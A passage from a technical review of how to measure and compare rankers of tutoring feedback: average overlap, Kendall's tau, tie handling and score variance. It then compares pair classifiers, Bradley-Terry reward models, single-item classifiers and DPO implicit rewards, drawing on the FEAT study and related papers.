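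So p appears to be 1, which gives every depth equal weight. The RBO formula is undefined at p = 1, because the factor 1 − p is zero while the sum is infinite. Software can avoid this by averaging the overlap over the visible depths instead. By default, the Python package *Rank-biased Overlap (RBO)* on PyPI returns 0.8333 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, which is their average overlap. Seo and colleagues don't name the code they used, but this package's default would explain their numbers. A reader who assumed PyTerrier's default would interpret the same scores very differently.

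The tuition example also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The ranker's average overlap is 0.88, but it ordered three of the ten pairs wrongly, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.7 and its tau is only 0.4. All three mistakes are among the last three replies, where average overlap penalises them least.

In the second example, Seo and colleagues report a score of 0.4166, but the two orders they print give 0.517. The orders have different first choices and share one reply in the top two, one in the top three and three in the top four, so the score is the average of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1. Half the pairs are in the right order, so tau is 0. A complete reversal would score 0.4166, but the printed orders aren't the reverse of each other. Either the score or one of the orders must be wrong. This is a good reason to recompute the averages over the test set from the rankers' outputs, although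 it doesn't mean that those averages are wrong too.

### The floor and the chance level

Average overlap can range from 0 to 1, but for two orders of the same five candidates it is always at least 0.417. The first four places of the two orders must share at least three candidates, because there are only five to choose from. In general, the first d places of two orders of the same n candidates share at least 2d − n candidates when that number is positive. Dividing this minimum by d gives the lowest possible agreement at each depth. For five candidates, these values are 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, which average 0.417. Seo and colleagues describe the score as at least 0.4.

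Of the 120 possible orders, 20 have the lowest average overlap, 0.417. One is the complete reversal, and another is CDEAB, which still gets four of the ten pairs right. The lowest score therefore doesn't separate a ranker that is systematically backwards from one that is merely bad. This matters because reversing a backwards ranker's output would give the right order.

The chance level is more important for reading a result. In a random order, each of the reference's top d candidates has a probability of d/n of landing in the ranker's top d. The two lists therefore share d × d/n candidates on average, which is a fraction d/n of the first d places. Averaging 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1 gives

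expected average overlap = (n + 1) / (2n)

Random guessing scores 0.75 on average with two candidates, 0.60 with five and 0.55 with ten. A score of 0.70 would therefore be worse than guessing with two candidates but well above chance with ten.

Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the remaining distance to a perfect score puts the results on a scale like tau's, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order:

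rescaled score = (AO − 0.6) / 0.4

After rescaling, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50, and 0.70 becomes 0.25. The tuition example's 0.8833 becomes 0.71, and the floor becomes −0.46. Rescaling makes it easier to see that 0.80 is twice as far above chance as 0.70, though the two scores look close on the original scale.

Two rankers can make different errors and still have the same average score, and rescaling the score won't distinguish them. Suppose one ranker orders half the items perfectly and the rest at random, while another always swaps the top two replies, giving BACDE. Both have an average overlap of 0.80. The first puts the best reply on top for 60% of items and has an average tau of 0.5, while the second never puts the best reply on top and has a tau of 0.8. If the second-best reply is nearly as good as the best, the second ranker is probably safer, because it never shows a bad reply.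 If the best reply is far better than the others, the first may be preferable.

The definition puts some limits on top-choice accuracy. An order with the wrong candidate first scores at most 0.80, and one with the right candidate first scores at least 0.717. An average of 0.90 therefore requires the right top choice for at least half the items, but an average of 0.70 can occur with any top-choice accuracy from 0% to 94%. Anyone who plans to use a ranker for best-of-N selection needs top-choice accuracy reported separately.

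### What to do with ties

When a pair classifier's verdicts on A, B and C form a cycle, the three can tie for first place, ahead of D and E. The ranker has then separated only seven of the ten pairs, and its score depends on the tie rule:

| Tie rule | Tau | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Luckiest way to break the tie (ABCDE) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unluckiest way (CBADE) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average over all ways to break it | 0.70 | 0.80 |
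| Correction for the pairs left undecided | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Tied candidates all share the top place | – | 0.86 |

The last three rows apply rules that Corsi and Urbano set out. When one of the lists is a reference, as in FEAT, they recommend averaging over all tie-breaks, which corresponds to a version of Kendall's coefficient called tau-a. Random tie-breaking would approach the same average over many repetitions, but any single draw is noisy.

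The correction in the fourth row corresponds to *tau-b*, which they recommend for comparing two lists when neither is a reference. It leaves tied pairs out of the count of right and wrong pairs and also shrinks the denominator:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(P − T₁)(P − T₂)]

Here P is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each list. In the example, tau-b is 7/√(7 × 10) = 0.84. A ranker that guessed the order of A, B and C would average 0.70, so leaving uncertain pairs tied raises the expected tau-b. That is reasonable for measuring how often a ranker's definite judgements are right, but less helpful for a tutoring system, which has to show one of the three tied replies anyway.

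In the fifth row, tied candidates count as truly equal, like athletes who share second place. Webber and colleagues took this view in their original work on RBO, while statisticians usually assume that tied candidates do have an order but that it is unknown.

Breaking ties by an arbitrary feature of the data is the worst option. Corsi and Urbano examined search rankings from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, and found ties in 72% of them. Sorting tied documents by ID number raised the RBO between systems because it put those documents in the same order in both lists. In a test like FEAT, where the reference has no ties, breaking ties in file order could raise or lower the score, depending on whether the file lists the stronger sources first.

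### How much the scores vary

We can learn very little about a ranker from its score on one item with five candidates. Tau can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a random order has about a 12% chance of reaching 0.6 or more. The standard deviation over random orders of five candidates is 0.41 for tau and 0.14 for average overlap.

Averaging over many items reduces this noise. On 475 items, a random ranker's average overlap would fall between 0.587 and 0.613 in 95% of tests. A result of 0.65 would be well above chance, even though it rescales to only 0.125. If a real ranker's scores vary about as much as random ones, its average also has a margin of error of about ±0.013, so a difference of 0.01 between two rankers would be hard to interpret.

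Pairs from the same item aren't independent, so treating them as separate observations overstates the precision of an accuracy score. For a ranker that guesses, treating the 4,750 pairs from the 475 items this way gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The correct margin is 1.8 points, because moving one candidate changes several pairs at once. A tester can correct for this by resampling whole items instead of pairs when computing the interval. To compare two rankers, a tester can take the difference between their scores on each item and compute an interval for the average difference, since an unusually hard item tends to lower both scores. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, and measuring that variation requires training each ranker more than once.

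Small tests of this kind are common, and their results are much less certain. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts to choose one for an automated judge of reports, each made up of a chart and a written insight. For each prompt, they picked five reports spread across the range of scores the judge had given, and four experienced data analysts compared those five in pairs. On the first of two datasets, the harshest prompt had the highest agreement, with an average tau of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.30 across the four analysts. With only four values, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 0.07 to 1, the maximum. The runner-up had a tau of 0.45, so the results are only weak evidence that the harshest prompt agrees better with analysts.

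A small spread across annotators can also be misleading. On the second dataset, another prompt had a tau of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.00, even though the analysts disagreed with each other. Each analyst's order differed from the judge's on three of the ten pairs, but not always the same three. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several annotators and equals 1 when all their orders are identical, was 0.65.

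An average can hide wide variation between items, even in a larger test. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank one another's answers to each question. They combined the six rankings into one and compared it with the models' overall order in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on model answers. With their preferred method of combining rankings, tau averaged 0.36 per question but ranged from −0.47 to 1.00. Its standard deviation was 0.36, the same as it would be if the six models were ordered at random. Some of the low values may come from correct judgements, because a weaker model sometimes gives the best answer to a particular question, which the overall order can't reflect.

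Gao and colleagues distinguish the per-question measure from one that first averages the rankings over all questions and then compares the combined order with the human one. The combined measure suits a developer who wants to know which model is best overall. For choosing one student's feedback, the per-question scores are what matter, especially the lowest. In Gao and colleagues' test, a quarter of the questions had a tau of 0.13 or less.

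### What a recent benchmark reports

Most benchmarks for reward models report either pairwise accuracy or how often the model picks the best of several answers. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that both measures are too simple for reward models that guide training. Some training methods generate a group of answers to the same prompt, score them and reinforce each one according to how it compares with the others. A wrong order in the middle of the list then affects what the model being trained learns, even if the top choice is right.

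Their benchmark tests how accurately a model ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. It has 842 instructions with an average of about seven answers each. People marked whether each answer met each of the instruction's requirements, such as a word limit or a particular tone. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. If each meets a requirement that the other misses, the benchmark records no preference between them. Annotators then reviewed the remaining pairs and discarded the ambiguous ones, keeping 71%. This produces a partial order, which can leave unclear pairs unranked, unlike a complete ranking of five items, which must order every pair.

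Wen and colleagues measure agreement with tau-b, partly because they need to account for ties. One of their two tests gives the judge a checklist of an instruction's requirements and scores each answer by the share it meets. An instruction with five requirements allows only six different scores, so among seven answers at least two must tie.

With the checklist, the best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached a tau-b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people doing the same task. In the other test, where judges assess the answers as a whole without a checklist, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.513. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached only 0.133, and several others scored below 0.10. If a model produces no ties and tau-b is computed only over pairs with a recorded preference, a score of 0.133 means that the model ordered about 57% of those pairs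 correctly.

The same reward models might not score as low on FEAT. Wen and colleagues took all the answers to each instruction in IF-RewardBench from a single language model, so that differences in style wouldn't reveal the ranking. FEAT's five replies come from sources as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-4, and larger differences in quality are easier to rank. A tau from one dataset therefore can't serve as a target for another, even though a tau of zero means the same thing in both.

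Wen and colleagues also checked whether a judge's score on IF-RewardBench predicts how well it selects answers. They collected 300 new instructions, generated eight answers to each and had 15 judges choose the best one. Scores on IF-RewardBench predicted the quality of the judges' choices better than scores on earlier benchmarks did. Annotators marked the new answers with the same kind of checklist that the benchmark uses, which probably explains part of that advantage.

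## Does a binary classifier rank as well as a pairwise reward model?

When Seo and colleagues trained and tested their rankers on human rankings, the pair classifier usually matched the scalar reward model. But the pair classifier reads two candidates together, so its result doesn't show how well a classifier that scores one candidate at a time would rank. Sun and colleagues tested such single-item classifiers and found that they often beat Bradley-Terry reward models, while other researchers have found the reverse. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the labels, such as how noisy they are and whether they come in pairs.

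### FEAT's results on human rankings

Seo and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models. Four were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one or three billion parameters, either base or already trained to follow instructions (IT). The fifth was Alibaba's three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, also trained to follow instructions. The team trained on 5,025 items, tested on 475 others and repeated each run with five random seeds, which vary random parts of training such as the order of the data. The table gives the average overlap with the annotators' order and the standard deviation over the seeds. The overlap expected by chance is 0.60.

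| Base model | Pair classifier | Reward model | RankNet | DPO | Vote of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.801 ± 0.006 | 0.803 ± 0.004 | 0.773 ± 0.005 | 0.765 ± 0.012 | 0.792 |
| Llama 1B IT | 0.804 ± 0.005 | 0.802 ± 0.006 | 0.772 ± 0.004 | 0.743 ± 0.024 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3B | 0.772 ± 0.056 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.779 ± 0.004 | 0.769 ± 0.024 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3B IT | 0.773 ± 0.056 | 0.802 ± 0.004 | 0.774 ± 0.007 | 0.770 ± 0.023 | 0.798 |
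| Qwen 3B IT | 0.806 ± 0.008 | 0.802 ± 0.007 | 0.791 ± 0.012 | 0.779 ± 0.002 | 0.811 |

On three of the five base models, the classifier and the reward model score within 0.004 of each other, too little to matter on a test of this size. On the two larger Llama models, the classifier trails by about 0.03, but its results there also vary more than ten times as much from seed to seed. Four runs at 0.80 and one at 0.66 would produce the reported mean of 0.772 and standard deviation of 0.056. Seo and colleagues don't report individual runs, so this breakdown is a guess. If it is right, the classifier normally ranks as well as the reward model but sometimes fails to train properly. A developer could catch a failed run by testing it on held-out items, so the average would understate how well a classifier ranks in practice.

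The reward models score 0.802 or 0.803 whatever their size, which suggests that the reference order may be limiting their scores. The annotators' two criteria can't separate every pair of replies, so part of the order may be close to arbitrary. If three replies met both criteria and the other two met neither, a ranker that applied the criteria perfectly and guessed the order of tied replies would average 0.775. With two good replies, one in between and two bad ones, as in the library example, it would average 0.875. If the rankers are already near such a limit, FEAT can't show which method would do best with more informative labels.

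RankNet scores 0.01 to 0.03 below the reward model on every base model, even though the two minimise the same function of the same scores. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this. On Llama 1B, for example, the gap is 0.030 and the standard deviations are only 0.004 and 0.005. The implementations probably differ, perhaps in how the program batches pairs, but Seo and colleagues don't discuss it. If an unrecorded detail can move the score by 0.03, a gap of that size between two other methods is weak evidence that one of them has the better objective. DPO scores lowest on all five base models but trails RankNet by only 0.004 to 0.029.

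The majority vote beats its best member only on Qwen, and only by 0.005. Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. If four rankers were each right on 75% of pairs and erred independently, at least three would be right on 74% of pairs, and they would split two to two on another 21%. Tossing a coin for the splits would raise accuracy to 84%. The real vote gains much less, presumably because rankers trained from the same base model on the same pairs share many mistakes. Seo and colleagues don't state a rule for split votes. Dropping one of the four rankers would make ties impossible.

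### Why the right order may be enough

The case that Sun and colleagues make for single-item classifiers rests on the point that a ranker needs only the right order. Since every misordered pair contains at least one wrongly classified text, a classifier's mistakes on single texts set an upper limit on its ranking error:

share of pairs misordered ≤ share of chosen texts called "lost" + share of rejected texts called "won"

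Training the classifier reduces the right-hand side and so lowers the limit, but the real ranking error can be far below it. A classifier with mediocre accuracy on single labels can even rank perfectly. In the library example, the best possible classifier calls A and B winners and D and E losers, and is wrong about C half the time whichever answer it gives. It gets 16 of the 20 won-or-lost labels right. Its four mistakes put the limit at four misordered pairs out of ten, but sorting by logit orders all ten correctly.

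Sun and colleagues also relate the classifier's score to the Bradley-Terry reward. Write u = eʳ for a text with reward r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, text i beats text j with probability uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ), so its overall chance of winning is the average of that fraction over its possible opponents. By Jensen's inequality, the average is at least uᵢ/(uᵢ + ū), where ū is the opponents' average u. Converting both sides to logits gives

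sᵢ ≥ rᵢ − log ū

where sᵢ is the logit of text i's chance of winning. The ideal classifier's score therefore never falls more than a fixed amount below the reward. The inequality alone doesn't guarantee the right order, but a simpler fact does. Against the same pool of opponents, a text with a higher reward always has a higher chance of winning.

All of this assumes correct labels. Sun and colleagues prove that a ranker which closely reproduces labels with some mistakes will also reproduce most of the true order. But if the ranker disagrees with the annotators on up to 5% of comparisons of any given difficulty, the proof requires the annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. With noisier labels, the evidence for classifiers comes from experiments.

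### How label noise changes the result

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments using six language models and prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each language model wrote ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt. Instead of people, an existing reward model, which they call "golden", supplied the true quality of each response. To imitate human error, they set the chance of a correct label to

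σ(β × difference in golden score)

With β = 1, the simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 cuts the overall share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%.

The rankers were much simpler than those in FEAT. Sun and colleagues converted each response into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained two small neural networks on the embeddings, one with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other as a single-item classifier. They also built a classifier from decision trees. Each ranker then chose the best of the 500 responses to every test prompt, and Sun and colleagues measured how much its choices raised the golden score.

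In the main comparison, with 40,000 labels and β = 1, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model. They were also ahead with as few as 5,000 labels, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse. But the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall win is therefore partly due to the noise setting, because β = 1 is towards the noisy end of the range Sun and colleagues tested.

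The 10% threshold may not carry over to human rankings of feedback. The simulated mistakes fall mostly on near ties and favour neither side, whereas people can make the same mistake consistently, such as preferring longer comments. The golden model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so a ranker could do well by learning that model's quirks. Sun and colleagues used a single default configuration for each type of ranker, and tuning might change which type performs better. Best-of-500 selection tests only the top of a long list, while FEAT's measure covers the whole order of five.

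Labels also improve when the texts in a pair differ more in quality, since annotators err most often on near ties. Sun and colleagues increased the differences by pairing responses to different prompts. Rankers trained on these pairs did better than rankers trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. Pairing across prompts helped little when the same-prompt pairs already consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

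FEAT's pairs probably resemble that last case more than the others, because many of them contain one reply from a small GPT-2 system and one from GPT-4. The labels should therefore be fairly accurate, which would favour the Bradley-Terry loss. But Seo and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so the error rate is unknown.

### Learning from labels that don't come in pairs

Single-item classifiers can use labels that a Bradley-Terry model can't, such as a user's reaction to one message with no rejected alternative. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand.

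Han and colleagues tested how training without pairs affects a model's accuracy, using Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people had chosen between two responses. They trained one model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on the same pairs with the single-item loss. They trained a third with the single-item loss on one randomly selected response from each pair, labelled 1 if people had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. They measured how often each model ordered held-out pairs correctly. The Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate. The model trained on unpaired responses was 3% behind, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 training samples.

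The gap doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone, because dropping one response from every pair also halves the number of texts to learn from. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the noise experiments. Sun and colleagues describe their range of error rates, from 5% to 38%, as realistic for human annotators. If more than a tenth of the human labels in the helpfulness data are wrong, their result implies that the classifier trained on pairs should have won, but the Bradley-Terry model beat both classifiers. One possible reason is that a ranker could be better at ordering two responses correctly but worse at finding the best of 500, or the reverse.

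FEAT's training items yield about 50,000 pairs, fewer than the number at which Han and colleagues found the gap between the two models to be marginal. A developer who already has rankings of that size should therefore train on the pairs. A single-item classifier suits thumbs-up reactions and similar labels, and a large enough dataset can make up for most of its disadvantage.

Unpaired labels can also be imbalanced. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, studied models that score each step of a solution, mostly in mathematics. In PRM800K, a widely used training set, 73% of the steps are labelled correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions are right, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake. Models trained on such labels tend to approve too many steps. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised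 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

Agrawal and colleagues show why wrong approvals are so damaging in best-of-N selection. Suppose a classifier accepts every good candidate but also accepts a share α of the bad ones, and the system picks at random from those it accepts. If a share p of all candidates is good, then as N grows, the chance of ending up with a good one approaches

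p / [p + (1 − p)α]

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the limit is 77%, however many candidates the system generates. Wrongly rejecting good candidates doesn't impose such a limit, but the system then needs more candidates. The result applies to yes-or-no verdicts. Sorting by the classifier's probability can do better if the bad candidates it accepts get lower probabilities than the good ones.

Agrawal and colleagues pair a correct step with an incorrect one that follows the same earlier steps, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. In a simulation, they trained two identical networks on the same pairs, one with this loss and one with the single-item loss. The Bradley-Terry network ordered close pairs more accurately. Their full method also cut the share of incorrect steps that the model approved from 69% to 47% on PRMBench, a test for step-scoring models. That improvement may not be due to the loss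 alone, because the full method also adds harder negative examples and introduces difficult pairs gradually.

FEAT's labels can't be lopsided in this way, because every pair contributes one winning text and one losing text.

### Offsets between items

Balanced labels can still mislead a model that scores one comment at a time if the general level of the labels varies between student answers. Suppose a generous marker gives two comments on one answer 5 and 4 points, and a strict marker gives two comments on another answer 3 and 2. The better comment leads by one point in both cases. A model trained to predict the points must also fit the gap between the worse comment on the first answer and the better comment on the second, which the texts may not explain. A model trained to predict the difference between comments on the same answer avoids this problem because the marker's generosity cancels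 out.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed this situation mathematically. They write the true score of response a to prompt x as

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

where f is the part that the model can learn and b is an offset that depends only on the prompt. They compare a model trained on the scores themselves with one trained on score differences between responses to the same prompt. When the model selects its scoring function from a finite set, their error bound for training on scores includes a term for the offset that more data doesn't remove. The bound for training on differences has no such term.

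For linear models, neither training on scores nor training on score differences is always better, because taking differences can discard useful information. If only 5% of the responses to a prompt contain a hint, two random responses differ in that respect less than 10% of the time, so the model learns nothing about the value of hints from most pairs. A model trained on scores learns something from every response. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues where informative pairs were rare, training on scores led to better choices when there was no offset, and training on differences became better as the offset grew.

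They also tested linear models on Llama 3.2 3B's responses to 1,000 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, training on differences led to significantly better choices for all three. With 512 responses, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%. The better method depended on the number of responses per prompt, and FEAT has only five.

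Lee and colleagues develop their theory for numerical scores and a squared-error loss, and leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work. A similar problem can still arise with won-or-lost labels, because they depend on how good the other replies to the item are. In the inequality above, log ū changes from item to item. A single-item classifier has to infer how good the other replies are without having them as input, whereas any such offset cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss.

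In FEAT, the same five sources write the replies to every item, so the quality of the competing replies should be fairly constant across items. A single-item classifier might therefore rank almost as well as the reward model, but Seo and colleagues didn't train one. The classifier would be more likely to rank worse than the reward model in a dataset where strong models answered some items and weak models answered others.

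### Comparing candidates directly

The pair classifier in FEAT seems to have an advantage over rankers that score one text at a time, because it can compare the two replies. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the candidates together helps. Their candidates were actions for an AI agent, such as using a particular software tool or clicking a particular part of a web page. They fine-tuned some versions of Qwen3.5 2B to score each candidate separately and others to read all the candidates together.

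The results were mixed. In choosing tools and functions, the best version that scored candidates jointly led the best one that scored them separately by less than three percentage points (93.4% to 91.1% on one benchmark). On a set of tasks that included simple games, separate scoring led by 62.6% to 41.6%. Much of that gap came from a platform game in which the same action was almost always right. The separate versions usually picked that action, while the joint ones never did and seemed to favour particular answer letters. An intermediate design, which processed the candidates separately but compared them in the scoring layer, brought no consistent gain. Most of these figures come from a single training run per version, so small differences mean little.

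A model must read the candidates together when the right choice depends on what the other candidates are. Suppose the task is to pick the middle price. Among 10, 20 and 30 the answer is 20, but among 5, 10 and 20 it is 10. A model that scores each price separately gives 10 and 20 the same scores in both cases, so it can't choose correctly in both. Even the joint model did poorly on such tasks until Li and colleagues added examples of them to its training data. It then got at least 99% right on new examples of the same kind and just over 80% right on prices outside the range it had trained on.

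FEAT's criteria, such as whether a reply is correct or reveals the answer, don't depend on what the other four candidates contain. A reward model therefore loses nothing in principle by scoring each reply separately, which fits its near tie with the pair classifier. The pair classifier would have an advantage if a teacher wanted a second comment that added something to the first.

Larger sets of candidates may make joint reading harder. In the web-page task with up to 16 candidates, the best joint version scored 26.3% and the best separate version scored 23.2%. With up to 64 candidates, the same joint version fell to 8.5%, while the best separate version reached 16.4%. The larger task also required 40 answer labels that were absent from the joint version's training data, so the number of candidates may not be the cause.

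A pair classifier avoids this difficulty because it reads only two candidates at a time. With five replies, a tutoring system could use either a pair classifier or a reward model. But the 500 responses per prompt in the experiments by Sun and colleagues would form 124,750 pairs, so scoring each response once is more practical. The best way to train the scorer depends on the labels. Accurate preference pairs are a reason to use the Bradley-Terry loss, particularly if the level of the labels varies between items. The evidence on noisy pairs conflicts, so it makes sense for a developer to train both kinds of scorer and compare them on held-out human rankings.

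## Why does a DPO-trained model often rank worse than a reward model?

A DPO-trained model and a scalar reward model can start from the same language model, learn from the same preference pairs and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute a candidate's score: the reward model uses an added scoring layer, and the DPO-trained model uses its implicit reward. In FEAT, the DPO-trained model did worse than the reward model on all five base models. Implementation details could explain one such result, but controlled comparisons on other data have often found the same thing.

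### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of ranker from three language models with two or seven billion parameters. They trained each ranker on one preference dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models averaged 76.7% accuracy and reward models averaged 76.6%. On other datasets, implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and reward models 66.3%, and the reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that using implicit rewards on unfamiliar data lowered accuracy by 3% on average and by 7% at most. With one model trained on Anthropic's data, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the reward model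 on held-out pairs but still 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets.

They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, the rankers learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a different language model wrote the responses. The reward model did better in both. The second test is the closest to what happens when a tutoring system replaces the model that drafts its feedback.

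However, when the smallest model was trained with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the reward model on two of the five other datasets.

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), provides similar but weaker evidence. A DPO-trained model ordered 55% of the benchmark's pairs correctly by implicit reward, compared with 62% to 70% for four scalar reward models. The models also differed in base model and training data, so the scoring method may not be the cause of the gap.

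### Raw probability gives a different ranking

A DPO-trained model can also rank texts by raw probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give the chosen text a higher probability than the rejected one. Most models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four well-known models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when each log-probability was divided by the text's length. Scores below 50% probably occur because raw probability favours short texts, while chosen texts tend to be longer.

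Training changed this ranking very little. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO and stopped at the lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. They prove that the raw ranking of a pair becomes correct only when the DPO loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected text minus its log-probability for the chosen text. In the earlier worked example, β was 0.1 and the reference model gave the two replies log-probabilities of −49 and −65, so c is 16 and the loss must fall to 0.18. The implicit reward orders the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below 0.69. The example's loss of 0.51 lies between these values, which is why the two rankings disagreed.

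Chen and colleagues chose raw probability because it determines what a model writes. That reason doesn't apply to a system that only orders existing replies, and their figures don't show that implicit rewards rank badly. The figures would matter for FEAT if Seo and colleagues left out the reference model when ranking, but it isn't clear from their description whether they did.

### One training step

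*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards. It examines how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of text the model hasn't trained on.

Razin and colleagues base their analysis on the model's *hidden representation* of a text, the list of numbers the model computes from the text so far. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that these representations stay fixed and that training changes only the final layer.

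A reward model's score is the inner product ⟨u, h⟩ of a trained vector u and the representation h of the whole text. After one step on a pair with representations h⁺ (chosen) and h⁻ (rejected), the score of a new text with representation h changes by

η · g · ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. If the new text's representation has an inner product of 0.9 with the chosen text's and 0.2 with the rejected text's, its score rises by 0.7 × η × g. The new text's words affect its score only through its representation. Training on a chosen hint can therefore raise the score of another hint phrased in completely new words, provided the base model represents the two similarly.

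For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new text and a token in the training pair. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts, meaning the representations just before the two tokens, by a coefficient ρ. Terms from the chosen text count positively and terms from the rejected text negatively. If the new text has token v and the training text has token w, then

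ρ = [1 if v = w, otherwise 0] − P(v in w's context) − P(w in v's context) + overlap

The overlap is the inner product of the model's two next-token distributions. When the two tokens are the same, ρ is positive and the update works much as it does in a reward model, but ρ can be negative when they differ, especially if the model assigns each token a high probability in the other's position.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each in both contexts, and spreads the rest over many other words. The overlap is about 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For "yes" and "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. For "sure" and "yes", it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48. As far as this term goes, training on a chosen text that contains "yes" lowers the reward of an otherwise identical text with "sure". Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one word leaves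 less for the words that could replace it.

### Words that training never covered

Razin and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. They assume fixed representations, one-token training responses, a sufficiently small learning rate, and training pairs that both kinds of ranker can fit perfectly. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

Under these conditions, both rankers learn to order every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5. Each training step raises the logit of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. It doesn't change the logits of unseen tokens, so their log-probabilities all shift by the same amount. Every implicit reward starts at zero because the trained model is initially identical to the reference model. The implicit rewards of any two unseen tokens therefore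 stay equal throughout training, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

The reward model can rank better than the DPO-trained model because its training turns u towards the *max-margin separator*, the shortest vector that scores every chosen training response at least one point above its rejected partner. After enough training, the reward model correctly orders every test pair that this separator orders correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the base model's representations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reward model will rank well.

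Real responses rarely consist entirely of unseen tokens, so Razin and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They also trained all the models' parameters instead of only the final layer. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". After training, the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

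Both kinds of ranker ordered the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the reward models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit rewards had an accuracy of only 0.022 for training prompts and 0.019 for new prompts. These are averages over four small language models with three training runs each, and other learning rates and values of β gave similar results. The max-margin separator computed before training already ordered all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for base models.

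An accuracy of 0.02 is far below chance, so the model had learned something that gave the wrong answer a higher implicit reward almost every time. Part of the reason may be a coincidence of wording, since two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", as do both agreeing paraphrases. A model that had learned to penalise "My" at the start of an answer would rank the paraphrases backwards. It would still be relying on particular words, but such accidents are much more likely with only eight different training answers than with a dataset of real feedback.

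### Results on ordinary preference data

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of ranker on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers to general requests with preferences from GPT-4. They used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and trained each three times. The table gives average pairwise accuracy. The rankers fitted the training pairs almost equally well, so undertraining doesn't explain the differences in accuracy.

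| Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| The same answers in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| The same answers in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 0.513 | 0.737 |
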